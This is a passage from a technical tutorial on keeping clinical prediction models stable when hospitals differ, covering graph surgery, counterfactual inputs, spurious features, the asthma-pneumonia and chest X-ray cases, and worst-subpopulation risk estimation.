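A model trained at the first hospital on aspirin and chest pain would still predict a 46.5% chance of cancer at the second, for a group in which 21.5% have it. With chest pain as the only predictor, the change between hospitals is about a third as large and in the opposite direction. Both models fail the criterion, and we can't tell from the graph which is worse.

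The last two rows show that adding a variable can work where removing one does not. If the hospital records smoking and the model uses it, this blocks the path from aspirin through smoking and leaves only the path through chest pain, which is stable. The developer can use the graph to see which missing variable would be worth collecting.

The 2019 preprint *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions* applies this to the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. The unstable edge runs from asthma to intensive care. If the data had included whether each patient received intensive care, a model using that variable along with asthma would have been stable. This works only if the graph is complete. Suppose doctors also sent the sickest patients to intensive care, but nobody recorded the severity of their illness. Intensive care would then be a collider between asthma and severity,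 and adding it to the model would open a new unstable path.

Subbaswamy and Saria give a procedure for finding a stable set of inputs. It starts with every recorded variable, looks for open unstable paths one edge long, then two, and so on, and removes the input at the far end of each. An ordinary model that uses the remaining inputs can always be fitted to the training data. But the procedure often discards stable information along with the unstable. In the lung cancer example, it discards the effect of cancer on chest pain, which is the same everywhere.

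### Intervening: the graph surgery estimator

Level 2 predictors keep that information by using the do-operator from the background section. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria imagine that something other than the doctors' habits assigned each patient the aspirin use that she actually had. This deletes every arrow into aspirin, including the one from smoking and the one from the square node. What remains is

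P(T | C, do(A)) ∝ P(T) × P(C | T, A),

where ∝ means that one divides by the total so that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer add up to 1. They call this the graph surgery estimator.

For a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the cancer term is 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.040, and the no-cancer term is 0.90 × 0.08 = 0.072. The estimate is 0.040 / (0.040 + 0.072), or 35.7%. It is the same at both hospitals because neither factor in these products depends on who gets aspirin. The developer can estimate both factors from the training records without knowing who smokes, since smoking affects chest pain only through cancer and aspirin.

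However, 35.7% is too low for the first hospital, where 46.5% of such patients have cancer, and too high for the second, where 21.5% do. It would be correct at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking.

In the running example, surgery on the test order lets the model keep the laboratory result:

P(Y | L, temperature, do(O)) ∝ P(Y) × P(temperature | Y) × P(L | Y, O).

For an untested patient, the last factor drops out. The test order itself no longer counts as evidence, so, leaving temperature aside, a result of 0 means a 50% chance of disease at every hospital and a result of 1 means 73%.

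One way to fit such a model is to reweight the training data. For a sepsis model with the same problem, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria modelled the probability that doctors would order a lactate test, given the patient's sepsis status, age and gender. They weighted each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the decision the doctors made. In the running example, a sick patient with a test gets a weight of 1/0.73 (about 1.4), and a healthy patient with a test gets 1/0.27 (about 3.7). For untested patients, the two weights are swapped. After weighting, the four groups are equally large, so the test order no longer predicts the disease.

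Butler and colleagues suggest a similar correction for the heart failure model, with weights based on each patient's chance of admission. Calculating these weights requires data on people the hospital did not admit, which hospital records alone cannot supply. The lactate weights require only that every kind of patient had some chance of each decision. If the training hospital never tested healthy patients, its records would contain no information about their results.

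A stable rule can still have an unstable error rate. If the surgery model in the running example uses only the test order and result, it is wrong for 31% of tested patients. It can only guess for untested patients, so it is wrong for half of them. Its error rate therefore ranges from 31% at a hospital that tests everybody to 50% at one that tests nobody.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria tested the surgery estimator on data simulated from the lung cancer graph, with continuous variables and 500 sets of randomly chosen effects. They compared it with a method that searches for stable inputs in data from ten environments, without a graph. That method should have chosen no inputs, but in 70% of the runs it chose all of them. Only the surgery estimator was consistently stable, though they gave it the correct graph, which is a considerable advantage.

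Their results on real data were less favourable. Using a causal graph they had only hypothesised, they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, training on three seasons of a year and testing on the fourth. The surgery estimator had the lowest average error of four methods in three of the eight tests. In another test, its mean squared error was 54.8, against 47.7 for ordinary regression.

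### When surgery cannot be computed

An interventional distribution is identifiable if the graph and the distribution of the recorded variables together determine it. Hidden causes can make it unidentifiable, even with unlimited data.

Suppose, contrary to the graph above, that aspirin might affect the risk of cancer. At the first hospital, 14.8% of people on aspirin have cancer, compared with 5.2% of the others. Aspirin, smoking or both could explain the difference. These explanations fit the same records but imply different values of P(T | do(A)), so the surgery estimate above has no single value. If the hospital recorded smoking, the developer could separate the effects of aspirin and smoking.

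A hidden common cause is not always fatal. Imagine that doctors choose between drugs partly by how ill a patient looks, that nobody records this impression, and that severity also affects the risk of death. The drugs affect that risk only by changing blood pressure. If the choice of drug is the unstable mechanism, no set of inputs gives a stable level 1 predictor, and even the average death rate depends on the policy. But the surgery estimator is identifiable:

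P(death | blood pressure, do(drug)) = Σ P(death | drug′, blood pressure) × P(drug′), summed over the drugs.

Averaging over the drugs removes the information that a doctor's choice gives about hidden severity. Pearl calls the causal graph in this example the front-door graph.

An existing method, the ID algorithm, can work these cases out automatically. It takes a graph and an intervention and returns either a formula in terms of the recorded data or a report that none exists. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria run it on every subset of the inputs with stable mechanisms, each time intervening on the inputs with unstable mechanisms. They then keep the formula that predicts best on held-out training data. They prove that any formula the search returns is stable, and that if it returns none, no stable surgery estimator exists. They also prove that surgery succeeds wherever choosing inputs does, and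 in some cases where it doesn't. The search can be slow, since 20 candidate inputs have more than a million subsets.

The search also considers deleting the arrows into the outcome. In the lung cancer example, this leaves only P(C | T, A), which works even if aspirin affects cancer or if the prevalence of cancer differs between hospitals, a case in which no level 1 predictor is stable. But for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain, the result is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.08), or 83%, as if half of all patients had cancer. This number may be useful for ranking patients, but it would be alarming as a diagnosis. If only the prevalence and the prescribing differ between hospitals, a hospital can multiply in its own prevalence. A prevalence of 10% gives 35.7% again.

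### Counterfactual inputs

Level 3 predictors use values that variables would have had under different circumstances. In the meningitis example, where smoking is not recorded, Subbaswamy and Saria replace the measured blood pressure with an estimate of what it would have been without beta blockers.

Suppose the training data show that the drug lowers blood pressure by 15 points. A patient who takes it and has a reading of 95 gets an adjusted value of 110, and the model uses only this value. On the graph, meningitis points to the adjusted value, and the adjusted value and beta blockers both point to the actual reading. The actual reading is now a collider that the model does not use, so the path from the drug through smoking is closed.

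The method requires more assumptions than surgery does. The developer must know the form of the equation for blood pressure and have a record of every cause whose effect will be subtracted. Subbaswamy and Saria also assume that the effects add up, so that the drug lowers blood pressure equally in people with and without meningitis. The correction works only for unstable paths that enter a variable through its causes. If the path leaves through one of the variable's effects, the adjusted value has the same problem. Subtraction also can't supply a missing laboratory result in the running example, because an untested patient has no result to adjust.

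The method can work well when its assumptions hold. In a simulation with two hospitals, an ordinary model's AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one) fell from 0.95 at the first hospital to 0.80 at the second. The counterfactual model scored 0.96 and 0.97. This advantage shrank as Subbaswamy and Saria added noise to the adjusted values. With enough noise, the counterfactual model did worse at the second hospital than a model that kept the unstable inputs.

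They also tested the method on real records from 27,633 patients, 388 of whom had a form of sepsis that affects blood clotting. To create a shift, they removed about 90% of the treated patients without sepsis from the training data. They measured performance as the area under the precision-recall curve, which penalises false alarms heavily when a disease is rare. The ordinary model scored 0.45 on similarly filtered data and 0.24 on unfiltered data, while the counterfactual model scored 0.38 and 0.30. The researchers made this shift themselves and knew where it was, so the result does not show how well the method would work in a real move between hospitals.

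For the meningitis graph, surgery on beta blockers would keep the same information without requiring the effects to be additive. Counterfactuals have a theoretical advantage when a variable has both stable and unstable arrows pointing into it, because a counterfactual can remove just one arrow, while surgery deletes them all. The switch to a stronger beta blocker is such a case, but the adjustment then requires knowing the strength of the local drug. If the new drug lowers blood pressure by 25 points and the model still adds back 15, a patient whose untreated pressure would be 110 has a reading of 85 and an adjusted value of 100. She looks more likely to have meningitis than she is, because the adjustment has not fully removed the effect of the unstable arrow from beta blockers to blood pressure.

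Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria show that any stable level 1 predictor can be rewritten as a level 2 predictor, and any level 2 predictor as a level 3 one. So if no stable level 3 predictor exists, there is no stable predictor at any of the three levels. But when they published in 2022, no algorithm was guaranteed to find a stable level 3 predictor whenever one existed, so a failed search did not prove that there was none.

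## How harm differs between spurious features and stable causes

The harm from a shift depends on which mechanism changes and how heavily the model relies on it. We can calculate this harm exactly in a small linear model.

### One cause and one effect

Let X1 be the amount of infection in a patient's blood on arrival, Y the resulting damage to her organs, which nobody can measure until later, and X2 the number of tests her doctors order. Zero on each scale is the average at the training hospital, so values can be negative. The graph is X1 → Y → X2, and the mechanisms are

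- X1 ~ N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1
- Y = bX1 + u
- X2 = gY + e

where u and e are independent noise terms, also with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b is the strength of the infection's effect on the organs, and g is the strength of the doctors' response to the damage. Both equal 1 at the training hospital. The example follows one by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*.

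At the training hospital, X1 and X2 are both noisy readings of Y. X1 differs from Y by u and X2 by e, so the best prediction is their average, (X1 + X2)/2. Its error is (u − e)/2, which gives a mean squared error of 0.5. A cause-only model predicts X1, so its error is u and its mean squared error is 1. Adding the test orders, X2, therefore halves the mean squared error.

The weights are equal only because the two noise terms have equal variance. If u has variance σ², the best weights are 1/(σ² + 1) on the cause and σ²/(σ² + 1) on the effect, so a model relies more on the effect when the known causes predict poorly. With σ² = 10, as in one of the training environments that Arjovsky and colleagues use, the effect gets 91% of the weight.

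Now suppose both models, with their weights fixed, move to a new hospital. Their mean squared errors there are

full model: [(2b − 1 − gb)² × E(X1²) + (2 − g)² + 1] / 4

cause-only model: (b − 1)² × E(X1²) + 1

where E(X1²) is the average of X1 squared, which is 1 at the training hospital.

### The cause's distribution shifts

Suppose the new hospital takes much sicker patients, so that the mean of X1 rises from 0 to 3. Average organ damage and average testing also rise by 3. The difference would be obvious in the two hospitals' data, but neither model's error changes. With b = g = 1, the terms that multiply E(X1²) are zero, so the errors stay at 0.5 and 1 however far X1 moves.

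The full model is safe here even though it uses an effect of the outcome. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog, 2018) uses this fact to build a method that models the outcome and its effects together, given the causes, so the model still holds when the distribution of causes changes. Patients with unknown outcomes can also help train the model, because their data still show how causes relate to effects.

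This protection disappears if another mechanism changes at the same time. If doctors at the new hospital order tests regardless of organ damage (g = 0), the full model's error is 1.5 for patients like those at the training hospital. If the mean of X1 also shifts to 2, which does no damage by itself, the error rises to 2.5.

### The link to the test orders shifts

If only g changes, the full model's error is

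0.5g² − 1.5g + 1.5

and the cause-only model's error remains 1.

| g | Variance of X2 | Full model's error | Cause-only model's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 (training) | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 5.5 | 0.375 | 1 |
| 3 | 19 | 1.5 | 1 |

At g = 0, the test orders are pure noise, but the model still gives them half the weight. A patient with X1 = 2 has expected organ damage of 2, and the model predicts 1 on average.

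At g = −1, doctors order more tests for patients with less damage, perhaps because the sickest go straight to a unit that keeps separate records. The test orders are as informative as they were in training, and a refitted model would again have an error of 0.5. The old model still takes more tests as a sign of more damage, so its error is seven times what it was. X1 and X2 each have the same distribution as before, and only the correlation between them has changed sign, so checking the inputs one at a time would not reveal the shift.

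The full model beats the cause-only model when g is between 0.38 and 2.62. Its error falls below the training level when g is between 1 and 2, because test orders are a clearer signal when doctors respond more strongly. Subbaswamy and colleagues found the same pattern in a different linear graph, where the unstable predictor beat the stable one, whose error was constant, only within an interval around the training value.

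### The outcome's mechanism shifts

Suppose instead that a new antibiotic clears the infection before it can harm the organs. The amount of infection on arrival no longer affects organ damage, so b = 0. The cause-only model still predicts severe damage for heavily infected patients, and its error doubles to 2. The full model's error rises only from 0.5 to 0.75, because doctors still order tests based on the damage patients actually have, and those orders partly correct the prediction.

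With g fixed at 1, the full model's error is 0.5 + (b − 1)²/4, while the cause-only model's is 1 + (b − 1)². The full model therefore has lower error at every value of b. Removing the test orders to protect against a change in testing policy makes the model more sensitive to a change in treatment.

Now let b = −1, which could happen if heavily infected patients get such intensive treatment that they end up with less damage than the others. At both this hospital and the one where g = −1, X1 has variance 1, X2 has variance 3 and their covariance is −1. Since all the variables are normal with mean 0, the inputs have the same joint distribution at the two hospitals.

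| | Full model's error | Cause-only model's error |
|---|---|---|
| Testing reversed (g = −1) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Effect of infection reversed (b = −1) | 1.5 | 5 |

Input data alone cannot distinguish the two hospitals, however much is collected, but the better model at one is the worse model at the other. Choosing a model therefore requires either measured outcomes or knowledge of what changed.

Arjovsky and colleagues show that the cause-only model is the only one with finite worst-case risk in their example. They assume that the equations for X1 and X2 can change in any way, but that only the amount of noise can change in the equation for Y, and only up to a limit. If b could also change without limit, the cause-only model's worst-case risk would be infinite too.

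### Non-causal and spurious features

Test orders protected the model when b changed but damaged it when g changed, though they did not cause the outcome in either case. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) objects that researchers had begun to call any feature "spurious" if it correlates with the outcome without causing it. The paper argues that the correlation is not spurious when the outcome causes the feature. Arjovsky and colleagues instead call a correlation spurious if we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

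Here, a non-causal feature is spurious only if its link to the outcome runs through an unstable mechanism. Body temperature in the running example is non-causal but not spurious, because a disease causes fever in much the same way everywhere. The test order is non-causal and spurious. If every hospital had to follow one national testing protocol, the test order would still be non-causal but would no longer be spurious.

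Past data can show whether a feature is spurious or a stable cause only if the link already differs among the hospitals that supplied the data. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, study features of the same form as X2, with a different slope in each environment. They prove that if the slope is the same in every environment, even unlimited data may fail to identify the stable part of the inputs. Data from a few hospitals with very different policies can therefore be more useful than data from many similar ones.

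### When a shift in the cause does harm

A shift in X1 was harmless in the linear model because the model had the right form and every patient was equally hard to predict, but neither condition is guaranteed to hold in general.

Suppose the true relation is curved, Y = X1 + 0.5X1² + u, and someone fits a straight line on X1 alone. With X1 centred on 0, the best line is 0.5 + X1. Its error is 0.5(X1² − 1) + u, and its mean squared error is 1.5, of which 1 is unavoidable noise. If the mean of X1 rises to 2 and its variance stays the same, the mean squared error rises to 9.5.

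The mechanism for Y has not changed. A patient with X1 = 3 has an expected outcome of 7.5 at both hospitals, and the line predicts 3.5 at both. Only 2% of the training patients had an X1 above 2, so mistakes there barely affected the fit, but half the patients at the new hospital are in that range. A model with a squared term would have an error of 1 at either hospital. The stability theorem guarantees that P(Y | X1) stays the same, but it doesn't cover a model that only approximates P(Y | X1).

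Adding a stable effect would help here too. If X2 = Y + e, the best linear model gives X2 a weight of 0.6 and the old line's prediction a weight of 0.4. Its error rises from 0.6 to 1.88, a far smaller increase than the cause-only model's.

A shift in causes can also do harm by bringing in patients whose outcomes are harder to predict. Suppose a prognosis model correctly assigns every patient a 10%, 50% or 90% risk of a heart attack. Its predictions of who will have one are wrong for one in ten patients in the 10% and 90% groups, and for half of those in the 50% group.

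| | Share at 10% risk | Share at 50% risk | Share at 90% risk | Error rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First clinic | 40% | 20% | 40% | 18% | 0.88 |
| Second clinic | 20% | 60% | 20% | 34% | 0.76 |

Each predicted probability is still correct at the second clinic, and no model with the same inputs could do better, so refitting would not help. Whether the shift is harmful depends on how the clinic uses the predictions. A doctor discussing risk with a patient can still trust the predicted probability, but a service that must identify which patients will have heart attacks will miss more of them.

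van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, turns this into a general rule. Case mix is the mix of patients that a clinic sees, and a shift in case mix changes how common the causes are. If a model predicts from causes, as in much of prognosis, its calibration survives and its discrimination (how well it separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not) generally changes. Calibration survives only if the model was well calibrated throughout the range of patients at the new clinic, which the straight line above was not.

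When a model diagnoses a disease from symptoms, the disease is the cause, and the pattern reverses. In a simulation by van Amsterdam, a symptom score averages 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. At every clinic, a random sick patient outscores a random healthy one 76% of the time. But a score of 1 means a 29% chance of disease in a screening programme where 20% are sick, and a 62% chance in a hospital where half are. The disease produces the symptom in the same way at both places, so the symptom is not spurious. Probabilities learned at one place are wrong at the other because the mechanism that produces the disease differs between the two.

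To test this rule, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 published checks of heart disease models on new patients. As the rule predicts, the variance of the change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognosis models as for diagnosis models. However, only 16 of the checks involved diagnosis models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so half of the rule went untested.

With labelled data from both places, one can separate a change in patients from a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) writes the change in average loss as

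(E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀],

where 0 marks the old environment, 1 the new one, and Z is the expected loss for a patient with given inputs. The first part covers the change in inputs and the second the change in outcomes given those inputs. In the heart attack and straight-line examples, the whole increase falls in the first part. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) goes further and distinguishes familiar but harder cases, like the patients at 50% risk, from cases that were rare or absent in training, like those with a high X1.

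In the linear model, the second part accounts for the whole increase both when g = −1 and when b = −1. We can therefore tell from the split that the relation changed, but not whether to ask the hospital about its testing policy or its treatments.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Asthma was the misleading feature in the pneumonia model that treated it as protective. Asthma can make pneumonia more dangerous, so it is a cause of the outcome rather than a symptom or a test order, and a rule to "use only causes" would have kept it.

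Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25% of asthmatic patients would die without intensive care and 5% would die with it, while 11% of other patients die. If the hospital sends 90% of asthmatics to intensive care, only 7% of asthmatics die. Asthma then appears to lower the risk of death by 4 percentage points, although without intensive care it would raise the risk by 14. This is a change in b. When the data omit intensive care, the measured effect of asthma combines the harm of the disease with the benefit of the care it triggers, and how much that care contributes depends on hospital policy.

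Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) how the problem was discovered in a mid-1990s project. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. A simpler system that produced readable rules learned the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The researchers knew ways to correct the networks for asthma, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers chose logistic regression because, although it had learned the same thing about asthma, they could see that and change it.

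Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a new kind of readable model to data on 14,199 of these patients and found the asthma effect again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same explanation. The model also predicted a lower risk for patients with no result for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. The missing result is the same kind of non-causal feature as the test order in the running example, so one model contained both a misleading cause and a feature that depends on testing habits.

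The proposed repairs are to set the asthma term to zero or to have an expert redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. In the invented example, the first repair would assign asthmatics the same 11% risk as everyone else, still less than half their risk without intensive care. The second needs an estimate of that risk, but the hospital's records contain little evidence of it because so few asthmatics went without intensive care.

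Whether the original model needs repair depends on its purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls it a good model for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they receive, and asthmatics die less often under that care. The same prediction is dangerous when a hospital uses it to decide who gets that care.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

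Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, describe a case closer to a shift in g. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images carried a pneumonia label, and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. The network trained on both sources had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

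The first figure overstated what the model could detect in a patient's lungs. The model scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set.

A separate network correctly identified which of these two sources an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. The metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were among the obvious clues, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the source. Even within Mount Sinai, the emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their portable X-rays apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a model built for one hospital could also use where an X-ray was taken to predict pneumonia.

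In Subbaswamy and colleagues' graph for this kind of problem, the hospital department is a hidden common cause of pneumonia and image style. Style does not cause pneumonia, and the link between them depends on which departments use which equipment and treat which patients. Style is therefore a spurious feature, although, unlike X2, it is not an effect of the outcome.

To test whether the model was exploiting this link, Zech and colleagues built training sets in which 5% of all patients had pneumonia but the split between the hospitals varied. When the rate was 5% at each hospital, the model scored 0.739 on new images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the model scored 0.899 on the two hospitals' images and 0.641 on Indiana's. Strengthening the link raised the score at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, which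 is hard to explain unless the model relied on the link. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia cases, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The Indiana test resembles g = 0, where the cue stops helping. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, tested a reversal. They trained text classifiers on documents from two sources, with the outcome about four times as common in one as in the other, then tested them with the two rates swapped. Each source still supplied half the documents, and half of all documents still had the outcome, so neither total changed. Accuracy in the worst-performing group fell roughly linearly as the shift grew. In predicting death from hospital notes, this worst-group accuracy was 0.37 after the swap. Discarding training notes until death was equally common in both sources raised it to 0.47.

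A cue can also be reliable at every hospital and still fail in use. Zech and colleagues point out that X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest tube that doctors inserted to treat it. A model that detects tubes might do well on records from any hospital, then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who have not yet been treated. The tube is a stable feature if the environments consist only of hospitals' past records, but it is spurious if they also include patients before treatment.

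The table collects the shifts worked out above. "Error" means mean squared error unless the table gives an error rate.

| Shift | Visible change in the inputs | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cause becomes more common, model has the right form | Large: infection and test orders both rise | None: error stays at 0.5 (full) and 1 (cause-only) |
| Cause becomes more common, straight line fitted to a curve | Large | Severe: cause-only error rises from 1.5 to 9.5 |
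| More borderline patients | More patients with middling risk factors | Error rate rises from 18% to 34%, but the probabilities stay correct |
| Disease becomes more common, model uses symptoms | Symptoms become more common | Ranking unaffected, but the model gives 29% where the true chance is 62% |
| Spurious link strengthens (g = 1.5) | Test orders vary more | None: full model's error falls from 0.5 to 0.375 |
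| Spurious link disappears (g = 0) | Test orders vary less | Full model's error triples to 1.5; cause-only error stays at 1 |
| Spurious link reverses (g = −1) | None in either input alone; their correlation reverses | Full model's error rises to 3.5; cause-only error stays at 1 |
| Cause stops affecting the outcome (b = 0) | None in the cause; test orders vary slightly less | Cause-only error doubles to 2; full model's error rises to 0.75 |
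| Cause's effect reverses (b = −1) | Identical to the reversed spurious link | Cause-only error rises to 5; full model's error rises to 1.5 |

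## Estimating worst-case risk from the worst subpopulation

The last section specified each shift in full, but more often an analyst knows which mechanism may change and not how. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, handle this case by searching the existing evaluation data for patients on whom the model does badly. If a model makes many mistakes on healthy people who have had a test, it will do worse at a hospital where such people are more common. The method finds the group of a given size with the highest average loss and estimates that loss, without any data from a second hospital.

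### What the user chooses

The user makes three choices:

- **The immutable variables, Z**, keep the distribution they have in the data.
- **The mutable variables, W**, may change their distribution given Z.
- **The share, 1−α**, is the size of the worst group as a fraction of the data.

All other variables keep their distribution given W and Z. The joint distribution is therefore P(Z) × P(W | Z) × P(the rest | W, Z), and only the middle factor changes. To study testing policy in the running example, we let Z be the disease and W the test order, so the middle factor is P(O | Y).

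Let μ(W, Z) be the model's expected loss for patients with given values of W and Z. In the running example, these are the four invented error rates. Let h(W, Z) be the fraction of each kind of patient that goes into the group, between 0 and 1. The worst-case risk is

R = the maximum over h of E[h(W, Z) × μ(W, Z)] / (1−α),

subject to E[h(W, Z) | Z] = 1−α for every value of Z.

Under the constraint, the subpopulation includes the same share of every kind of patient that Z distinguishes, for example half of the sick and half of the healthy. Without it, the search would mix a change in testing with a change in who the patients are. Subbaswamy and colleagues saw this with a real diagnostic model. When they let all the model's inputs shift, the worst 60% of patients had a very different age distribution from the full sample, but when they let only test orders shift, the age distribution stayed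 the same.

The search uses expected losses because a policy cannot pick out the individual patients whom the model will get wrong. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) shows that, for an ordinary classifier, the error rate among the individually worst cases depends only on the overall error rate. For any model that is wrong for 23.1% of patients, the worst half would contain all the mistakes and so have an error rate of 46.1%.

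### The running example by hand

In the running example, the unrounded testing rates are 26.9% for healthy patients and 73.1% for sick ones. Suppose the share is 0.5, so we want the worst half of each group.

Among the healthy, the model does worse on tested patients, with an error rate of 0.30 against 0.10. All the tested patients go into the worst half, and untested ones fill the remaining 23.1 percentage points:

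(0.269 × 0.30 + 0.231 × 0.10) / 0.5 = 0.2076.

Among the sick, it does worse on untested patients, with an error rate of 0.60 against 0.20:

(0.269 × 0.60 + 0.231 × 0.20) / 0.5 = 0.4152.

Half of all patients are sick, so the worst-case risk is the average of the two, 0.311, compared with the original risk of 0.231. The table gives the results for other shares.

| Share (1−α) | Healthy patients tested | Sick patients tested | Worst-case risk |
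|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 26.9% | 73.1% | 0.231 |
| 0.8 | 33.6% | 66.4% | 0.251 |
| 0.5 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0.311 |
| 0.269 or less | 100% | 0% | 0.450 |

Doctors test half of all patients in every row, so the overall testing rate doesn't show the damage. At a share of 0.5, they already test healthy patients slightly more often than sick ones. At 0.269 or less, they test every healthy patient and no sick ones, a policy that Thams and colleagues call implausible.

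If nothing were immutable and the search could select patients by both disease and test order, 73% of the worst half would be sick, and its error rate would be 0.334. Holding disease fixed keeps the search from changing the share of sick patients, but the result is still an average over sick and healthy patients. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes, for a related measure, that averaging lets a low tail risk in one place offset a high one elsewhere. Here, the average error rate of 0.311 includes a rate of 0.415 among the sick, which a hospital would probably want to see separately.

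### Replacing the search with a threshold

With continuous variables there are infinitely many ways to choose a group, but the problem has an equivalent form, its dual, that avoids the search:

R = E[η(Z) + max(μ(W, Z) − η(Z), 0) / (1−α)].

Here η(Z) is a conditional quantile, the expected loss that separates the worst 1−α share of patients with a given Z from the rest. Every patient contributes this threshold to the risk estimate. Patients above it also contribute the amount by which their expected loss exceeds it, scaled up because they make up only part of the data.

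At a share of 0.5, the threshold is 0.10 for healthy patients and 0.20 for sick patients. For sick patients, the formula gives 0.20 + 0.269 × (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.5 = 0.4152, as before.

### Estimating it from data

In practice μ is unknown, because the data contain only each patient's actual loss. The analyst must estimate both μ and η, usually with flexible machine learning methods. These methods tend to smooth away extremes, so putting their estimates directly into the formula can give a biased answer.

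Subbaswamy and colleagues correct for this as follows:

1. Split the evaluation data into several parts, or folds.
2. For each fold, use the other folds to fit a model μ̂ that predicts the loss from W and Z. Then fit η̂, the threshold for each value of Z, by quantile regression on the predicted losses.
3. Apply both to the patients in the fold left out, so that no patient's own loss influences her predictions. This is called cross-fitting.
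4. Average the following quantity over all patients, where ℓ is the patient's actual loss and ĥ is 1 if μ̂ is above η̂ and 0 otherwise:

η̂ + max(μ̂ − η̂, 0) / (1−α) + ĥ × (ℓ − μ̂) / (1−α).

The first two terms are the threshold formula with estimates in place of the true values. The third uses the difference between actual and predicted losses for patients in the worst group to correct for the loss model's errors.

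For example, suppose the loss model predicts an error rate of 0.50 for untested sick patients, when the true rate is 0.60. At a share of 0.5, the first two terms average 0.284, which is too low. The third term adds 0.027 on average, which gives the correct total of 0.311. In general the correction leaves a small error, but here it is exact because the mistaken prediction still puts the right patients in the worst group.

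The 95% confidence interval is R̂ ± 1.96 × √(σ̂² / N), where R̂ is the estimate, N is the number of patients and σ̂² is the average squared difference between a patient's contribution and R̂. With 10,000 patients in the running example, the interval is about ±0.013 at a share of 0.5, compared with ±0.008 for the ordinary error rate.

This interval is valid only if the largest errors in μ̂ and η̂ shrink fast enough as the data grow. A thousand times as much data must reduce them at least tenfold. This requirement is fairly mild, since the error of a simple average would shrink about 32-fold. If the two models converge to the wrong answer, the estimate itself may be wrong as well as the interval.

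In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) argue that the 2021 estimator does not correct for errors in its threshold, which it takes from the other folds rather than the held-out one, and that the estimator's proof is wrong. They study the case with no immutable variables, and their own estimator chooses the threshold on the held-out fold.

A simple case suggests that this objection is mistaken. Suppose expected losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the share is 0.5. The true threshold is then 0.5 and the worst-case risk is 0.75. If the estimated threshold is 0.6, the 2021 formula gives 0.76, so a threshold error of 0.1 changes the result by only 0.01. A threshold error of 0.01 would change it by only 0.0001. Small threshold errors have little effect whenever losses are spread continuously around the threshold. Exactly a share 1−α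 of patients then lie above the true threshold, so raising it slightly adds about as much to the formula's first term as it takes from the second.

### When the worst group describes a policy

The method can be run on any choice of W and Z, but the result can be interpreted as a change of policy only if the causal graph justifies it. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this interpretation is valid if W is a single variable, no hidden variable is a common cause of others in the graph, and Z contains every variable that is not a descendant of W. The most important requirement is that Z includes the direct causes of W. In the running example, the disease is the only cause of the test order, so the condition holds.

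If there are hidden common causes, Z must also include every variable connected to W by a two-headed arrow or a chain of them, along with the parents of those variables.

Leaving a cause out of Z makes the result misleading. As we saw when drawing the graph, if doctors test feverish patients and Z omits temperature, the error rates change with the testing policy, but the method assumes they stay fixed.

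Including an effect of W in Z is also a mistake. If Z contained the laboratory result, the search would have to change who gets tested without changing the distribution of results, which no hospital could do.

Adding a harmless variable to Z also has a drawback. If Z includes age, the worst case may be a policy of basing tests on age, even if doctors now ignore age.

### The sepsis study

Subbaswamy and colleagues tried the method on a model for diagnosing sepsis. They had four years of emergency department records from a hospital they call Hospital A, covering 278,947 encounters, 2.1% of them with sepsis. They held out 10,000 patients for evaluation and trained a random forest on the rest, using vital signs, laboratory results, age, gender and indicators of which tests were missing. The immutable variables were sepsis, age and gender, and the mutable ones were the test orders.

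In smaller worst groups, the model was less accurate and test orders were less strongly correlated with sepsis. The researchers concluded that the model would do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, which fits its use of a test order as a sign of illness.

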